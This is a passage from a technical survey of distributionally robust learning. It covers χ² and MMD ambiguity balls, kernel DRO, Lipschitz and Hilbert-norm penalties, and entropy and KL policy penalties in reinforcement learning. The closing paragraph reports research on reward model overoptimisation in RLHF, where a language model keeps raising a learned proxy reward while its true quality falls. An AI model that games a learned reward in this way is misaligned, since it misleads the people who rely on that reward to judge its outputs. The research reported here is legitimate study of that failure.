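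### Points the sample does not contain

A reweighted sample contains only the original examples, so these balls do not cover readings from the clinic's new instrument, described in the section on linear regression, even if each reading changes only slightly.

Part of the limitation comes from centring the ball on the sample. Kuhn and colleagues describe work in control theory that centres a KL penalty on a normal distribution instead. The adversary can then alter the noise distribution without a fixed limit, though it is penalised for doing so, and can produce values that never occurred in the data. It still cannot produce values that the central distribution rules out, so the protection depends on how well that distribution is chosen.

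The Cauchy-Schwarz argument also works for the true distribution P, without a sample. If the deployment distribution Q changes the probabilities under P by a mean squared relative amount of at most r, then

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + √(r × variance of the loss under P).

P and Q may be continuous, but Q must not contain any kind of case that is impossible under P, so the bound covers a change in the mix of cases. If older patients make up 20 per cent of a hospital's training population and 40 per cent of next year's, their weight doubles and the weight of the other patients falls by a quarter, so r = 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.25. A model with a mean loss of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 then has a risk of at most 0.5 next year. This radius does not depend on N. For 10,000 patients, it is about 900 times the radius needed to allow for sampling error.

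The bound is often loose because the adversary can select individuals within each group as well as change the mix of groups. If the average loss is 0.7 for older patients and 0.2 for the rest, next year's risk is 0.4. It would reach the bound of 0.5 only if the additional patients were the hardest cases.

An adversary that reweights individual examples also puts more weight on mislabelled ones. If one example in 100 has a high loss and all the others have the same low loss, a radius of 0.25 multiplies that example's weight by six, however high its loss is. If its label is wrong, the model is then trained with more weight on an error.

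### Misclassification loss and groups

The title of *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) asks a question to which the answer can be no. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the variance depends only on the error rate p, and the worst-case error over a χ² ball is

p + √(r p(1 − p)), or 1 if this is larger.

The worst-case error never falls as the ordinary error p rises, so a classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error, and robust training cannot reduce it further. The same is true of other φ-divergences, because the adversary can raise the error only by shifting weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones.

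In the hospital example, this objective depends only on how many patients a classifier gets wrong, not on which ones. Classifier A errs on half of the older patients and none of the others, while classifier B errs on a tenth of each group. Both have an error rate of 10 per cent and, at r = 0.25, a worst-case error of 25 per cent. But if the share of older patients doubles, A's error rate rises to 20 per cent while B's stays at 10 per cent.

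In practice, practitioners train classifiers on the log-loss or a similar surrogate, for which the worst case depends on more than the error rate. The experiments above show that the robust classifier can differ from the ordinary one in this setting. But this difference comes from the shape of the surrogate loss, so it need not match the shift the user has in mind.

In group DRO, the user specifies the possible shifts directly by dividing the training data into groups. The adversary may change the weight of each group but not the relative weights within it. If it may choose any mix of groups, the worst-case risk is the highest average loss of any group. In the example this is 50 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B, so minimising it selects B, the better choice, even with the misclassification loss. A wrong label also matters less, because the adversary cannot raise the weight of a single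 example. However, the user has to know the relevant groups and label the training data by group, and the estimate of a small group's average loss is noisy.

### Networks that fit every example

Reweighting can change the fitted model only if reducing the loss on some examples increases it on others. Suppose a single number θ must predict every outcome, with squared error, and the outcome is 0 for 90 per cent of examples and 1 for the rest. Ordinary training gives θ = 0.1. A χ² ball of radius 0.25 lets the adversary raise the second group's share to 25 per cent, which gives θ = 0.25, and group DRO gives θ = 0.5. A network flexible enough to predict each example separately reaches zero loss under all three objectives. The variance of the loss is then zero, every weighting gives the same risk, and the adversary does not affect which of the many perfect fits training selects.

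These fits can differ greatly on new data from a rare group. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues studied such networks on tasks that included telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. They grouped the photographs by type of bird and background, and waterbirds on land were rare. Group DRO needed a strong ℓ2 penalty or early stopping to improve accuracy on the worst group. Both keep the network from fitting every training example, so losses still differ between groups. The linear models in Duchi and Namkoong's HIV experiment needed neither, because ordinary training still misclassified 5.5 per cent of the training examples.

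## Hilbert-norm penalties: kernel methods and the MMD ball

An adversary with an MMD budget of ε may both move examples and reweight them. The corresponding penalty is ε times the RKHS norm of the loss. In most cases this penalty is only an upper bound on the worst-case increase in expected loss, and finding the exact increase takes more work.

### From the kernel average to the penalty

Write μ_Q for the kernel average E_Q[k(z, ·)] of a distribution Q, so that the MMD between Q and the sample is the RKHS norm ‖μ_Q − μ_P̂‖. The RKHS has an inner product in which ⟨f, k(z, ·)⟩ = f(z) for every function f in the space. Averaging both sides over Q gives

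E_Q[f] = ⟨f, μ_Q⟩,

so an expected value is linear in the kernel average. Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, apply this to the loss. If the loss ℓ lies in the RKHS, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P̂[ℓ] = ⟨ℓ, μ_Q − μ_P̂⟩ ≤ ε‖ℓ‖

for every Q in the ball. Hence

worst-case risk ≤ L̂(θ) + ε‖ℓ‖.

To reach the bound, the adversary would have to move the kernel average to μ_P̂ + εℓ/‖ℓ‖. But the weights in a kernel average must be nonnegative and add up to 1, and most functions within ε of μ_P̂ can't be produced by such weights. Suppose the kernel is the Gaussian kernel of the background section, the only example is at 0, and the loss is ℓ(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2), which is the kernel function k(2, ·) and has norm 1. The empirical risk is 0.135, so the bound at ε = 0.1 is 0.235. The function that attains it is k(0,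 ·) + 0.1·k(2, ·), which puts a weight of 1 at 0 and 0.1 at 2, for a total of 1.1. In a real distribution, any weight added at 2 must be taken from somewhere else. Transferring 7.6 per cent of the mass from 0 to 2 moves the kernel average by the full 0.1 and raises the risk to only 0.201.

The bound is exact if moving from the original distribution in the direction of the loss gives another probability distribution. For the loss k(2, ·) − k(0, ·), the adversary does best by moving mass from 0 to 2, which it can do until no mass is left at 0.

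### A radius that does not depend on dimension

The kernel average of the sample is the mean of N independent vectors k(zᵢ, ·) in a Hilbert space. Its expected squared distance from μ_P is the variance of one such vector divided by N, just as for an average of numbers. If k(z, z) = 1, as with the Gaussian kernel, each vector has length 1 and the variance is at most 1. The dimension of z does not enter. Staib and Jegelka use a version that holds with probability 1 − δ:

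MMD(P, P̂) ≤ (2 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√N.

At 95 per cent confidence the right-hand side is 4.45/√N, or 0.141 for 1,000 examples and 0.044 for 10,000. A ball of this radius contains the true distribution even if that distribution is continuous, whereas no φ-divergence ball around the sample contains a continuous distribution. The radius also shrinks much faster than the N^(−1/d) of a Wasserstein ball. When the ball contains the true distribution, the penalised risk is an upper bound on the true risk for all models at once.

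This guarantee is conservative because the ball contains many distributions besides P. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) points out that an MMD ball with a bounded kernel contains every distribution made by replacing a small enough share of the data with anything at all. Under the Gaussian kernel, two distributions are never more than √2 apart, so with 1,000 examples the adversary can replace almost 10 per cent of the sample. If a model has an average loss of 0.10 and a largest possible loss of 1, its worst-case risk is therefore at least 0.19. By comparison, if each loss is 0 or 1, the textbook 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the risk of one fixed model is 0.116.

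The bound can also depend on dimension through the norm. With a Gaussian kernel, the norm of a product of functions of separate coordinates is the product of their norms. A hundred factors of norm 1.1 give a norm of about 13,800, and multiplying this by a small radius still gives a useless bound.

An MMD ball can also allow for two kinds of deployment shift at once. With the Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, an extra radius of 0.2 covers the clinic's new instrument, whose readings differ from the old ones by a root mean square of 0.2. If the share of older patients also rises from 20 to 40 per cent, a fifth of the probability mass moves, which adds at most 0.2 × √2 = 0.28. A ball of radius 0.48 covers both changes, but it also lets the adversary replace a third of the patients, so the bound will often be too pessimistic to use.

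### The norm of the loss and the norm of the model

Kernel ridge regression minimises MSE(f) + λ‖f‖², where the predictor f is a function in an RKHS. This penalises the model, whereas the MMD penalty applies to the loss, so the two penalties can be very different. Suppose the outcome is a fixed function h of the features, as Staib and Jegelka assume. The model f = h then has zero loss everywhere, so its MMD penalty is zero however complicated h is, while its ridge penalty ‖h‖² may be large.

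The loss (f − h)² involves the unknown h, so nobody can calculate its norm directly. Expanding the square reduces the problem to the norms of f², fh and h². Even these are awkward, because the product of two functions in an RKHS need not lie in the same space. Staib and Jegelka solve this for Gaussian kernels. Write ‖·‖_σ for the norm that belongs to the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)). They prove that

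‖fg‖_{σ/√2} ≤ ‖f‖_σ · ‖g‖_σ.

The bandwidth has to change because the product of two Gaussian bumps is a narrower bump. If the bumps have width σ and centres x and y, their product is a bump of width σ/√2 at their midpoint, scaled by exp(−‖x − y‖²/(4σ²)). The two sides of the inequality are equal when the bumps coincide, but when they are 2σ apart, the left side is 0.37 and the right side is 1. For weighted sums of bumps, the inequality follows from writing both sides as traces of matrices and applying tr(XY) ≤ tr(X)·tr(Y), which holds for positive semidefinite X and Y.

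If the MMD now uses the narrower bandwidth σ/√2, the triangle inequality gives

worst-case risk ≤ MSE(f) + ε( ‖f²‖_{σ/√2} + ‖h²‖_{σ/√2} + 2‖f‖_σ‖h‖_σ ).

The radius stays the same, since k(x, x) = 1 for every bandwidth. Applying the product inequality again replaces the bracket by (‖f‖_σ + ‖h‖_σ)², which is at most 2‖f‖_σ² + 2‖h‖_σ². The last term does not depend on f, so minimising the ridge objective with λ = 2ε minimises an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The connection is looser than in linear regression, where ridge regression and the robust problem have the same minimiser.

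Staib and Jegelka use the bracket to give a new proof that kernel ridge regression generalises. If ‖f‖_σ and ‖h‖_σ are at most Λ, then with probability 1 − δ the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most

(8Λ²/√N)(1 + √(log(1/δ)/2)).

The standard bound, which comes from a different argument, has the same form, but its square-root term is half as large. At 95 per cent confidence, the robust argument gives a bound of 17.8Λ²/√N, about 1.4 times the standard bound of 12.9Λ²/√N.

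The robust bound can recover this loss when f² has a much smaller norm than the product inequality allows. Suppose f and h each consist of nine unit bumps, all far apart. Then ‖f‖² is 9, but ‖f²‖ is only 3, because the squared norms of separate bumps add. The robust bound is now 107/√N, and the standard bound is 116/√N.

### A penalty on f²

The difference suggested a new method to Staib and Jegelka, which penalises both ‖f‖_σ and ‖f²‖_{σ/√2}. One convenience of kernel ridge regression is that its solution is always a weighted sum of kernel functions centred at the training examples. The new penalty does not guarantee this. For any such sum f = Σ aᵢk_σ(xᵢ, ·), however, the norm is easy to calculate. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the coefficients aᵢ and K the kernel matrix for the wider bandwidth √2σ. Then

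‖f²‖²_{σ/√2} = tr((DK)⁴).

Their experiment uses this norm as the only penalty and compares it with the usual ‖f‖². The target is h = k(1, ·) − k(−1, ·) with σ = 1, a positive bump next to a negative one, for which ‖h‖² is 1.73 and ‖h²‖ is 1.22. The population is 10,000 points drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the true risk is known. In an easy setting, they train on 1,000 points with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 added to the outcomes. In a hard setting, they train on 100 points with noise of variance 1, about two and a half times the mean square of h.

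The experiment averages over 100 repetitions in the easy setting and 1,000 in the hard one, for a range of penalty weights λ. With the best λ for each penalty, the penalty on f² gave a lower true risk in both settings. It also appeared less sensitive to λ, since the risk rose only slowly when λ was too small. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the experiment uses one target function in one dimension. The noise also violates the assumption that the outcome is a function of the features, so the experiment tests how the penalty performs in practice but doesn't test the bound behind it.

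### Restricting the adversary to the sample

Outside kernel methods, the RKHS norm of a loss is usually out of reach. Staib and Jegelka then let the adversary change only the weights of the examples, as in a φ-divergence ball, but still measure the change by the MMD. Let ℓ be the vector of the N losses, 1 the vector of ones and K the kernel matrix of the examples. As long as no weight reaches zero, the worst-case risk is exactly

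ℓ̄ + ε√( ℓᵀK⁻¹ℓ − (1ᵀK⁻¹ℓ)²/(1ᵀK⁻¹1) ).

If the bandwidth is so small that distinct examples have almost no similarity, K is the identity matrix and the root equals √N·s, where s is the standard deviation of the losses. This is the standard-deviation penalty of the previous section, with χ² radius r = Nε². For the losses 0, 1, 1 and 2, a radius of ε = 0.141 gives r = 0.08 and the same weights as before. If all pairs of examples are equally similar, the penalty is the same up to a constant factor.

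In general, the kernel makes it cheap to shift weight between similar examples. With two examples whose losses differ by Δ and whose similarity is k, the penalty is

ε|Δ|/√(2(1 − k)).

For Δ = 1 and the Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, this is 0.71ε if the examples are 5 units apart, 1.13ε if they are 1 apart and 10.0ε if they are 0.1 apart. At short distances the root is almost equal to the distance itself, so the penalty is ε times the slope of the loss between the examples. The bandwidth therefore decides whether the penalty behaves like a standard deviation or like a Lipschitz constant measured on the sample. (For the closest pair, the formula holds only up to ε = 0.05, where one example has lost all its weight.)

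An adversary that can also place probability outside the sample is at least as strong as one restricted to it, so Staib and Jegelka conclude that, with a suitable kernel, MMD DRO regularises at least as strongly as the standard-deviation penalty. The restricted version loses the guarantee on the true risk because its distributions are all supported on the training examples. Using the radius from the concentration result with K equal to the identity does not restore the guarantee. This kernel assigns no similarity to different examples, so the training examples give no information about new ones. At that radius ε√N is 4.45, so the penalty is 4.45 standard deviations whatever the sample size.

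### Kernel DRO: an exact dual

The upper bound has two weaknesses: the loss must lie in the RKHS, and the adversary may use functions that describe no distribution. Zhu, Diehl and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, remove both. They look for a constant f₀ and a function f in the RKHS such that f₀ + f is at least as large as the loss at every possible data point. For any Q in the ball,

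E_Q[ℓ] ≤ f₀ + E_Q[f] ≤ f₀ + E_P̂[f] + ε‖f‖.

The second inequality is Staib and Jegelka's bound, applied to f instead of the loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that the smallest value of the right-hand side, over all permitted f₀ and f, equals the worst-case risk. The proof requires data in a closed and bounded domain, but the loss may be non-convex in θ and its Lipschitz constant may be unknown. With a kernel that can approximate any continuous function, f₀ + f can closely approximate almost any loss.

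In the earlier example, choosing f = ℓ and f₀ = 0 gives the same bound as before, 0.235. A better choice is f₀ = 0.547 and an f with norm 0.675 and value −0.412 at the data point, which lowers the bound to 0.547 − 0.412 + 0.067 = 0.203. The sum f₀ + f equals the loss at 0 and near 1.9, and lies above it elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues show that the worst-case distribution puts mass only where the two are equal. Here an almost optimal adversary moves 7 per cent of the mass to 1.9 and shifts the rest by 0.02, so it both reweights and moves the data.

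The constraint that f₀ + f lie above the loss is hard to enforce because it must hold at infinitely many points. Checking it only at the training examples can understate the worst-case risk, as an example from Zhu and colleagues shows. The data consist of one point at 0, the loss is max(0, |θ + x| − 1), and the kernel is Gaussian with bandwidth √2. Checking the constraint only at 0 makes θ = 0 appear to have a worst-case risk of 0. But at the radius they use, 1.12, the ball contains the distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 2, whose risk is 0.5, and the distribution with all its mass at 2, whose risk is 1.

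Zhu and colleagues handle the constraint in two ways. The first checks it on a finite set of points chosen from the whole domain, which gives a convex problem if the loss is convex in θ. This restricts the adversary to those points, so the computed value can be too low. The second draws new points at every training step and penalises violations. This method also works for neural networks.

The kernel determines which changes the adversary can make to a distribution without moving it any distance in MMD. With a linear kernel, the MMD depends only on the means, so two normal distributions with mean 0 have an MMD of zero whatever their variances, and every ball that contains one contains the other. With the kernel (1 + x·x′)² and a radius of zero, the ball contains all distributions with the same mean and covariance as the sample. Ambiguity sets defined by mean and covariance, which go back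 to Scarf's newsvendor problem, are therefore a special case.

Their first experiment adapts a least-squares problem from El Ghaoui and Lebret. A 10 × 10 feature matrix depends on one uncertain number, and the training data are ten draws of that number between −0.5 and 0.5. The test draws come from a range up to five times as wide. Ordinary training deteriorated quickly as the test range widened. Robust optimisation, which minimises the worst-case loss over values between −1 and 1, deteriorated least but was more conservative, and Kernel DRO lay between the two. Once the test range is more than twice as wide as the training range, some test values fall outside the domain where either robust method has a guarantee.

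In the second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and attacked the test images with PGD. Adversarial training was the most accurate under large perturbations and the least accurate on clean images. Kernel DRO again fell in between and lost little accuracy on clean images. The kernel ball provides only part of this protection, because Zhu and colleagues also limited the domain to images within 0.5 of a training image in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which built information about the type of attack into the method. They describe both experiments as illustrations, not benchmarks, and add that existing statistical rules for choosing ε do not carry over to perturbed test data.

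### Losses without an upper limit

The restriction to a bounded domain is essential. If a kernel satisfies k(z, z) ≤ κ² everywhere, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives |f(z)| ≤ κ‖f‖, so every function in the RKHS is bounded. Chen and colleagues point out that a loss with no upper limit therefore cannot lie in the space. Its norm is formally infinite, so the bound L̂(θ) + ε‖ℓ‖ is vacuous. Squared error with normally distributed outcomes is an example, if the outcome counts as part of the data.

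A sharper bound cannot help, because the worst case itself is infinite, as the background section noted. Approximating the domain by a finite set of candidate points only hides the problem. Chen and colleagues warn that the answer may then depend on the most extreme candidate, which tends to become more extreme as the set grows.

Their remedy is to learn from the data a region that, with high confidence, contains at least a chosen share of the true distribution. The adversary can place its replacement data only inside this region. The worst case becomes a weighted average of the mean loss and the largest loss within the region. A separate term, based on a moment of the loss, covers the part of the distribution outside it. This method does not use the MMD ball. One can keep the ball by using a bounded loss or a domain with known limits instead.

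### Lipschitz and Hilbert norms as one kind of penalty

The type-1 Wasserstein distance and the MMD are both integral probability metrics, which means that each is the largest gap between two expectations over a class of test functions. Husain (2020), in *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs*, derives a penalty for all of them. Suppose the loss, after subtracting some constant b, equals Θ times a test function. The gap between its expectations under Q and the sample is then at most Θ times the distance, so

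worst-case risk ≤ L̂(θ) + εΘ.

The constant b costs nothing because it has the same expectation under every distribution. The smallest Θ for each class is a familiar quantity.

| Distance | Test functions | Penalty per unit of radius |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 Wasserstein | Lipschitz constant at most 1 | Lipschitz constant of the loss |
| MMD | RKHS norm at most 1 | Smallest RKHS norm of the loss minus a constant |
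| Total variation | Values between −1 and 1 | Half the range of the loss |
| Fisher | Mean square at most 1 under a reference distribution | Standard deviation of the loss under that distribution |
| Sobolev | Mean squared gradient at most 1 under a reference distribution | Root mean square gradient of the loss under that distribution |

The first row is the Lipschitz penalty. Kuhn and colleagues credit its worst-case interpretation to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018). When the reference distribution is the sample itself, the Fisher distance is exactly the square root of the χ² divergence, which gives the standard-deviation penalty again.

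Subtracting a constant from the loss can improve Staib and Jegelka's bound. For example, the loss 1 − exp(−x²/2) tends to 1 far from the origin, whereas functions in the Gaussian RKHS tend to 0, so the loss has infinite norm. Subtracting 1 leaves −k(0, ·), which has norm 1, so the worst-case risk is at most L̂(θ) + ε.

Husain also gives an exact identity for the worst-case risk minus the empirical risk. It splits the loss into two parts, h₁ + h₂. The adversary can raise the expectation of h₁ by at most the gap between its maximum and its sample mean, and that of h₂ by at most εΘ(h₂), where Θ(h₂) is the factor for h₂ without subtracting a constant. The smallest sum of these two bounds over all splits equals the difference in risk. His example is the loss t + sin 2t with a Wasserstein radius of 1 around a normal distribution with mean 0. The Lipschitz penalty is 3, while the split h₁ = sin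 2t and h₂ = t gives a bound of 1 + 1 = 2. For an MMD ball, Husain's identity is Zhu and colleagues' dual in different notation, with h₂ as their f and the maximum of h₁ as their f₀.

The simple penalty is exact only under a condition that Husain states in terms of classification. The loss must be an optimal penalised critic, meaning a function that separates the sample from some other distribution as well as the penalty allows. For the MMD, the loss meets this condition if it is proportional to the kernel average of a distribution at distance ε minus the kernel average of the sample. The loss k(2, ·) − k(0, ·) from the first example meets the condition, but k(2, ·) alone does not.

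### RKHS norms for deep networks

Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, treat a convolutional network as a function in the RKHS of a specially constructed kernel and penalise its norm there. This norm cannot be computed, so they approximate it from above and below. The approximations include spectral-norm penalties, input-gradient penalties and adversarial training, all covered in earlier sections.

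A lower bound follows from the inner product. If the kernel never places two inputs further apart in its Hilbert space than they are as inputs, then

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖δ‖₂.

The largest change in output from a perturbation of a given length, divided by that length, is therefore a lower bound on ‖f‖. Adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations reduces a bound of this kind, and a gradient penalty reduces its limit as the length goes to zero. The spectral norms of the layers give approximations from above. Bietti and colleagues also propose combining penalties of both kinds to approximate the norm more closely.

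Reducing a lower bound on the Hilbert norm does not guarantee a small norm, just as small gradients at the training examples do not guarantee a small slope between them. A penalty based on a proven upper bound does protect against movements of the inputs within a type-1 Wasserstein ball, because the norm limits the network's Lipschitz constant by the inequality above. The same is true of the kernel classifiers in the section on logistic regression. The penalty gives no similar guarantee for the MMD ball, because Staib and Jegelka's theorem uses the norm of the loss and does not apply directly to the norm of the network.

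## Sequential decisions with uncertain rewards: entropy and KL penalties on the policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions, and each action influences the situations it meets later, whereas the predictions in the earlier sections don't affect later examples. Training often adds a penalty here too, but on the agent's action probabilities instead of its parameters. If the penalty is convex, the penalised objective equals a worst case over a set of reward functions.

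### States, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the agent's problem. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a with probability π(a|s). It receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). The function π is its policy. A discount factor γ below 1 gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ. The value v(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

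v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) v(s′) ].

If every reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, then v = 1 + 0.9v, so v = 10. Taking the maximum over actions instead of the average gives the equation for the best achievable value.

Let d(s) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s, normalised to sum to 1 over states. The occupancy μ(s, a) = d(s)π(a|s) is the share for each state-action pair. The expected return is the average reward under μ divided by 1 − γ. For a fixed policy, the return is therefore linear in the rewards, and an adversary who changes only the rewards cannot affect μ. An adversary who changes the transitions also changes μ, which makes the problem much harder to analyse.

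Supervised learning resembles a one-step MDP in which the input is the state, the prediction is the action and the negative loss is the reward.

### From a policy penalty to a set of rewards

Take a single state with action probabilities π and a convex penalty Ω(π). The convex conjugate of the penalty is

Ω*(u) = max over π of { π·u − Ω(π) }.

Under mild conditions, taking the conjugate twice returns the original function, so Ω(π) is the maximum over u of π·u − Ω*(u). Substituting this into the penalised reward gives

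π·r − Ω(π) = min over u of { π·(r − u) + Ω*(u) }.

An adversary now lowers the reward of each action a by u(a), or raises it if u(a) is negative, and pays the price Ω*(u). Adding a constant to every u(a) lowers the first term by that constant and raises the price by the same amount, because the probabilities add up to 1. The adversary therefore loses nothing by choosing the constant that makes the price zero. Hence

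π·r − Ω(π) = min { π·r′ : Ω*(r − r′) ≤ 0 }.

This identity holds exactly for every policy, and the set of rewards r′ does not depend on the policy. If the limit is ε instead of 0, the right-hand side falls by ε for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. In an MDP with such a penalty in every state, the adversary solves this problem separately in each state.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) went in the other direction, from a set of rewards to a penalty. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) restates the 2021 theorem. If the reward changes in each state come from a closed, convex and bounded set, the worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation with a penalty. The penalty in a state is the largest expected loss of reward that the set allows there. If every reward may fall by up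 to b, for example, the penalty is b for every policy and the robust agent behaves like an ordinary one. If the changes to the rewards in a state may have a Euclidean length of up to b, the penalty is b‖π‖₂. Because the actions share this budget, randomising lowers the penalty, from b for an agent that always takes the same action to 0.71b for one that splits evenly between two.

### Entropy, and KL from the uniform policy

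The most common choice is to add a bonus αH(π), where H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the action probabilities and α is called the temperature. The penalty is then −αH(π), and its conjugate is α log Σₐ exp(u(a)/α). The adversary may choose any rewards r′ with

Σₐ exp( (r(a) − r′(a))/α ) ≤ 1.

No term in the sum can exceed 1, so the adversary can raise rewards but not lower them. It helps the agent least by choosing r′(a) = r(a) − α log π(a), which adds the least to the rewards of the most probable actions.

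Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0, and α = 1. The best policy is proportional to exp(r(a)/α), which gives probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. The adversary raises the first reward by 0.313 and the second by 1.313, so both become 1.313 and the agent is indifferent between the two actions.

With the entropy bonus, the worst case is an increase in rewards, which seems odd. Replacing the bonus with a penalty on the KL divergence from the uniform policy makes the interpretation more natural. With A actions, this penalty is αΣₐ π(a) log(Aπ(a)), which equals −αH(π) plus the constant α log A. The change therefore lowers every reward in the set by α log A, which is 0.693 in the example. The table compares three policies.

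| Probabilities | Adversary's rewards, entropy | Worst-case return | Adversary's rewards, KL from uniform | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, infinite | 1.000 | 0.307, infinite | 0.307 |
| 0.731, 0.269 | 1.313, 1.313 | 1.313 | 0.620, 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.693, 0.693 | 1.193 | 1, 0 | 0.500 |

The ranking of the policies is the same in both cases. With the KL penalty, the adversary may lower the better action's reward if it raises the other's, but it cannot lower their average. The penalty therefore protects against mistakes about which action is better, but not against overestimating both rewards.

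In a longer problem the constant can change the policy, because the agent receives it at every step. Jiralerspong and colleagues describe this effect in systems that build proteins one amino acid at a time. Suppose a finished sequence has a reward of 10 and each of the 160,000 ways to extend it by four amino acids has a reward of 0. An agent with an entropy bonus of temperature 1 stops with a probability of only 12 per cent, because the many poor extensions together outweigh the one good sequence. With a KL penalty from the uniform policy, it stops with a probability of 99.9 per cent. But the KL penalty averages over the options at each step, so it gives too little weight to a high reward that is several steps away among many poor ones. Jiralerspong and colleagues propose a penalty that interpolates between the entropy bonus and the KL penalty.

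### Three accounts, and a bound for changed transitions

Earlier papers established the reward interpretation at different levels of generality. *Regularized Policies Are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) covers convex penalties on the occupancy μ as a whole. *Your Policy Regularizer Is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) works out the sets for the KL divergence and a related family of divergences, and discusses the indifference seen in the example. In a longer problem, the best policy makes the adversary's reward plus the discounted future value equal for all actions in a state.

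Eysenbach and Levine (2022), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, treat the entropy bonus and add a result for changed transitions. It applies to an episode of T steps with positive rewards. Let P̃ be the changed transition probabilities. The return under P̃ is an average under P of the return times the ratio of the two probabilities of the whole episode. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this average is at least the average of the logarithms. The log-ratios then play the part of reward changes, and the entropy argument applies to them. The result is

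worst-case return ≥ T·exp( E Σₜ [ (1/T) log r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(next state | sₜ, aₜ) + H(π | sₜ) ] − ε ),

where ε limits the expected sum over the steps of log Σ P/P̃, and the inner sum runs over actions and possible next states.

This is only a lower bound. To maximise it, the agent must train on the logarithm of the reward plus a bonus for unpredictable next states, so ordinary training with an entropy bonus maximises a different quantity. The bound is also loose. If transitions are deterministic and there are A actions, the set contains the original environment only when ε is at least T log A. An ε this large cancels the largest possible entropy bonus, so the bound is at most T times a geometric mean of the rewards.

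The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push an object to a goal, and put an obstacle in the object's way only at test time. The policy trained with an entropy bonus often steered the object round the obstacle, whereas the policy trained without the bonus almost always ran into it.

### The entropy of the states visited

An entropy bonus on actions can leave the agent dependent on a single route. Suppose two corridors, each ten steps long, lead to the same large reward, and every step offers two buttons. In the wide corridor, both buttons move the agent forward. In the narrow corridor, one button moves it forward and the other ends the episode. With a temperature of 1 and no discounting, pressing buttons at random in the wide corridor earns an entropy bonus of 10 log 2, so the agent chooses that corridor with probability 1,024/1,025.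 If something then blocks the wide corridor, the agent almost always fails.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study a bonus αH(d) on the entropy of the visit frequencies instead. In the example, this agent splits evenly between the corridors, so blocking one costs it half of its successes. The bonus also has an exact reward interpretation, with states in place of actions. Let r(s) be the policy's average reward in state s, and let S be the number of states. Then E[r] + α(H(d) − log S) − ε is the worst-case return over all rewards r′ with

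α log( (1/S) Σₛ exp( (r(s) − r′(s))/α ) ) ≤ ε.

The adversary's average reward in state s is r(s) − α log(S·d(s)) − ε, so the adversary lowers rewards most where the agent spends the most time. The paper's table of adversarial rewards omits the constant α log S. With action entropy, the adversary responds only to the action probabilities within each state.

The temperature α determines how much the adversary can concentrate its changes. As α goes to zero, the set approaches all rewards that fall by at most ε in every state, and as α grows without limit, it approaches all rewards that fall by at most ε on average. With two states and ε = 0.5, an adversary that changes only the first state's reward can lower it by 0.57 at α = 0.1, by 0.83 at α = 1 and by 0.98 at α = 10.

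Ashlag and colleagues prove a lower bound for changed transitions that is much like Eysenbach and Levine's. Adding an action-entropy bonus at the same temperature leaves the set of transitions unchanged but loosens the bound. They do not claim that either bound is tight. They also prove that no penalty that ignores the rewards can exactly equal a worst case over transitions. If every reward is the same, the transitions do not affect the return, so such a penalty would have to be zero. For any temperature, there are problems in which entropy bonuses worsen the average of the worst outcomes by an arbitrarily large amount, because they do not favour routes with predictable returns.

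Ashlag and colleagues trained agents to cross an empty grid from one corner to the opposite one. They used the largest bonus that reduced ordinary performance by less than 5 per cent, and tested each method with 25 random seeds. The agents with a state-entropy bonus also had a small action-entropy bonus to stabilise training. These agents did significantly better than the others when a large wall blocked part of the grid, and better when the goal moved to a random place. With small obstacles scattered everywhere, both kinds of entropy helped, and action entropy had a slight advantage. State entropy also did better in an object-pushing task with a wall between the object and the goal.

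The state-entropy bonus needs more data than the action-entropy bonus because the agent has to estimate its visit frequencies from sample runs. With D-dimensional states, the error shrinks like n^(−1/D) in the number n of runs. Halving it takes 64 times as many runs in six dimensions, compared with four times for action entropy. With too few runs, the bonus can encourage the fixed routes it is meant to discourage. An agent that estimates the entropy from a single run does best by following the longest fixed route to the goal, because that route visits the most states. In the pushing task, the advantage over action entropy was no longer clear with four runs per estimate. Performance without the wall hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the loss.

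### Language models with a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a one-step problem in which the prompt is the state and a complete response is the action. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score highly on the learned reward r̂. Too much training on r̂ can make the responses worse. Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that r̂ kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model first rose and then fell.

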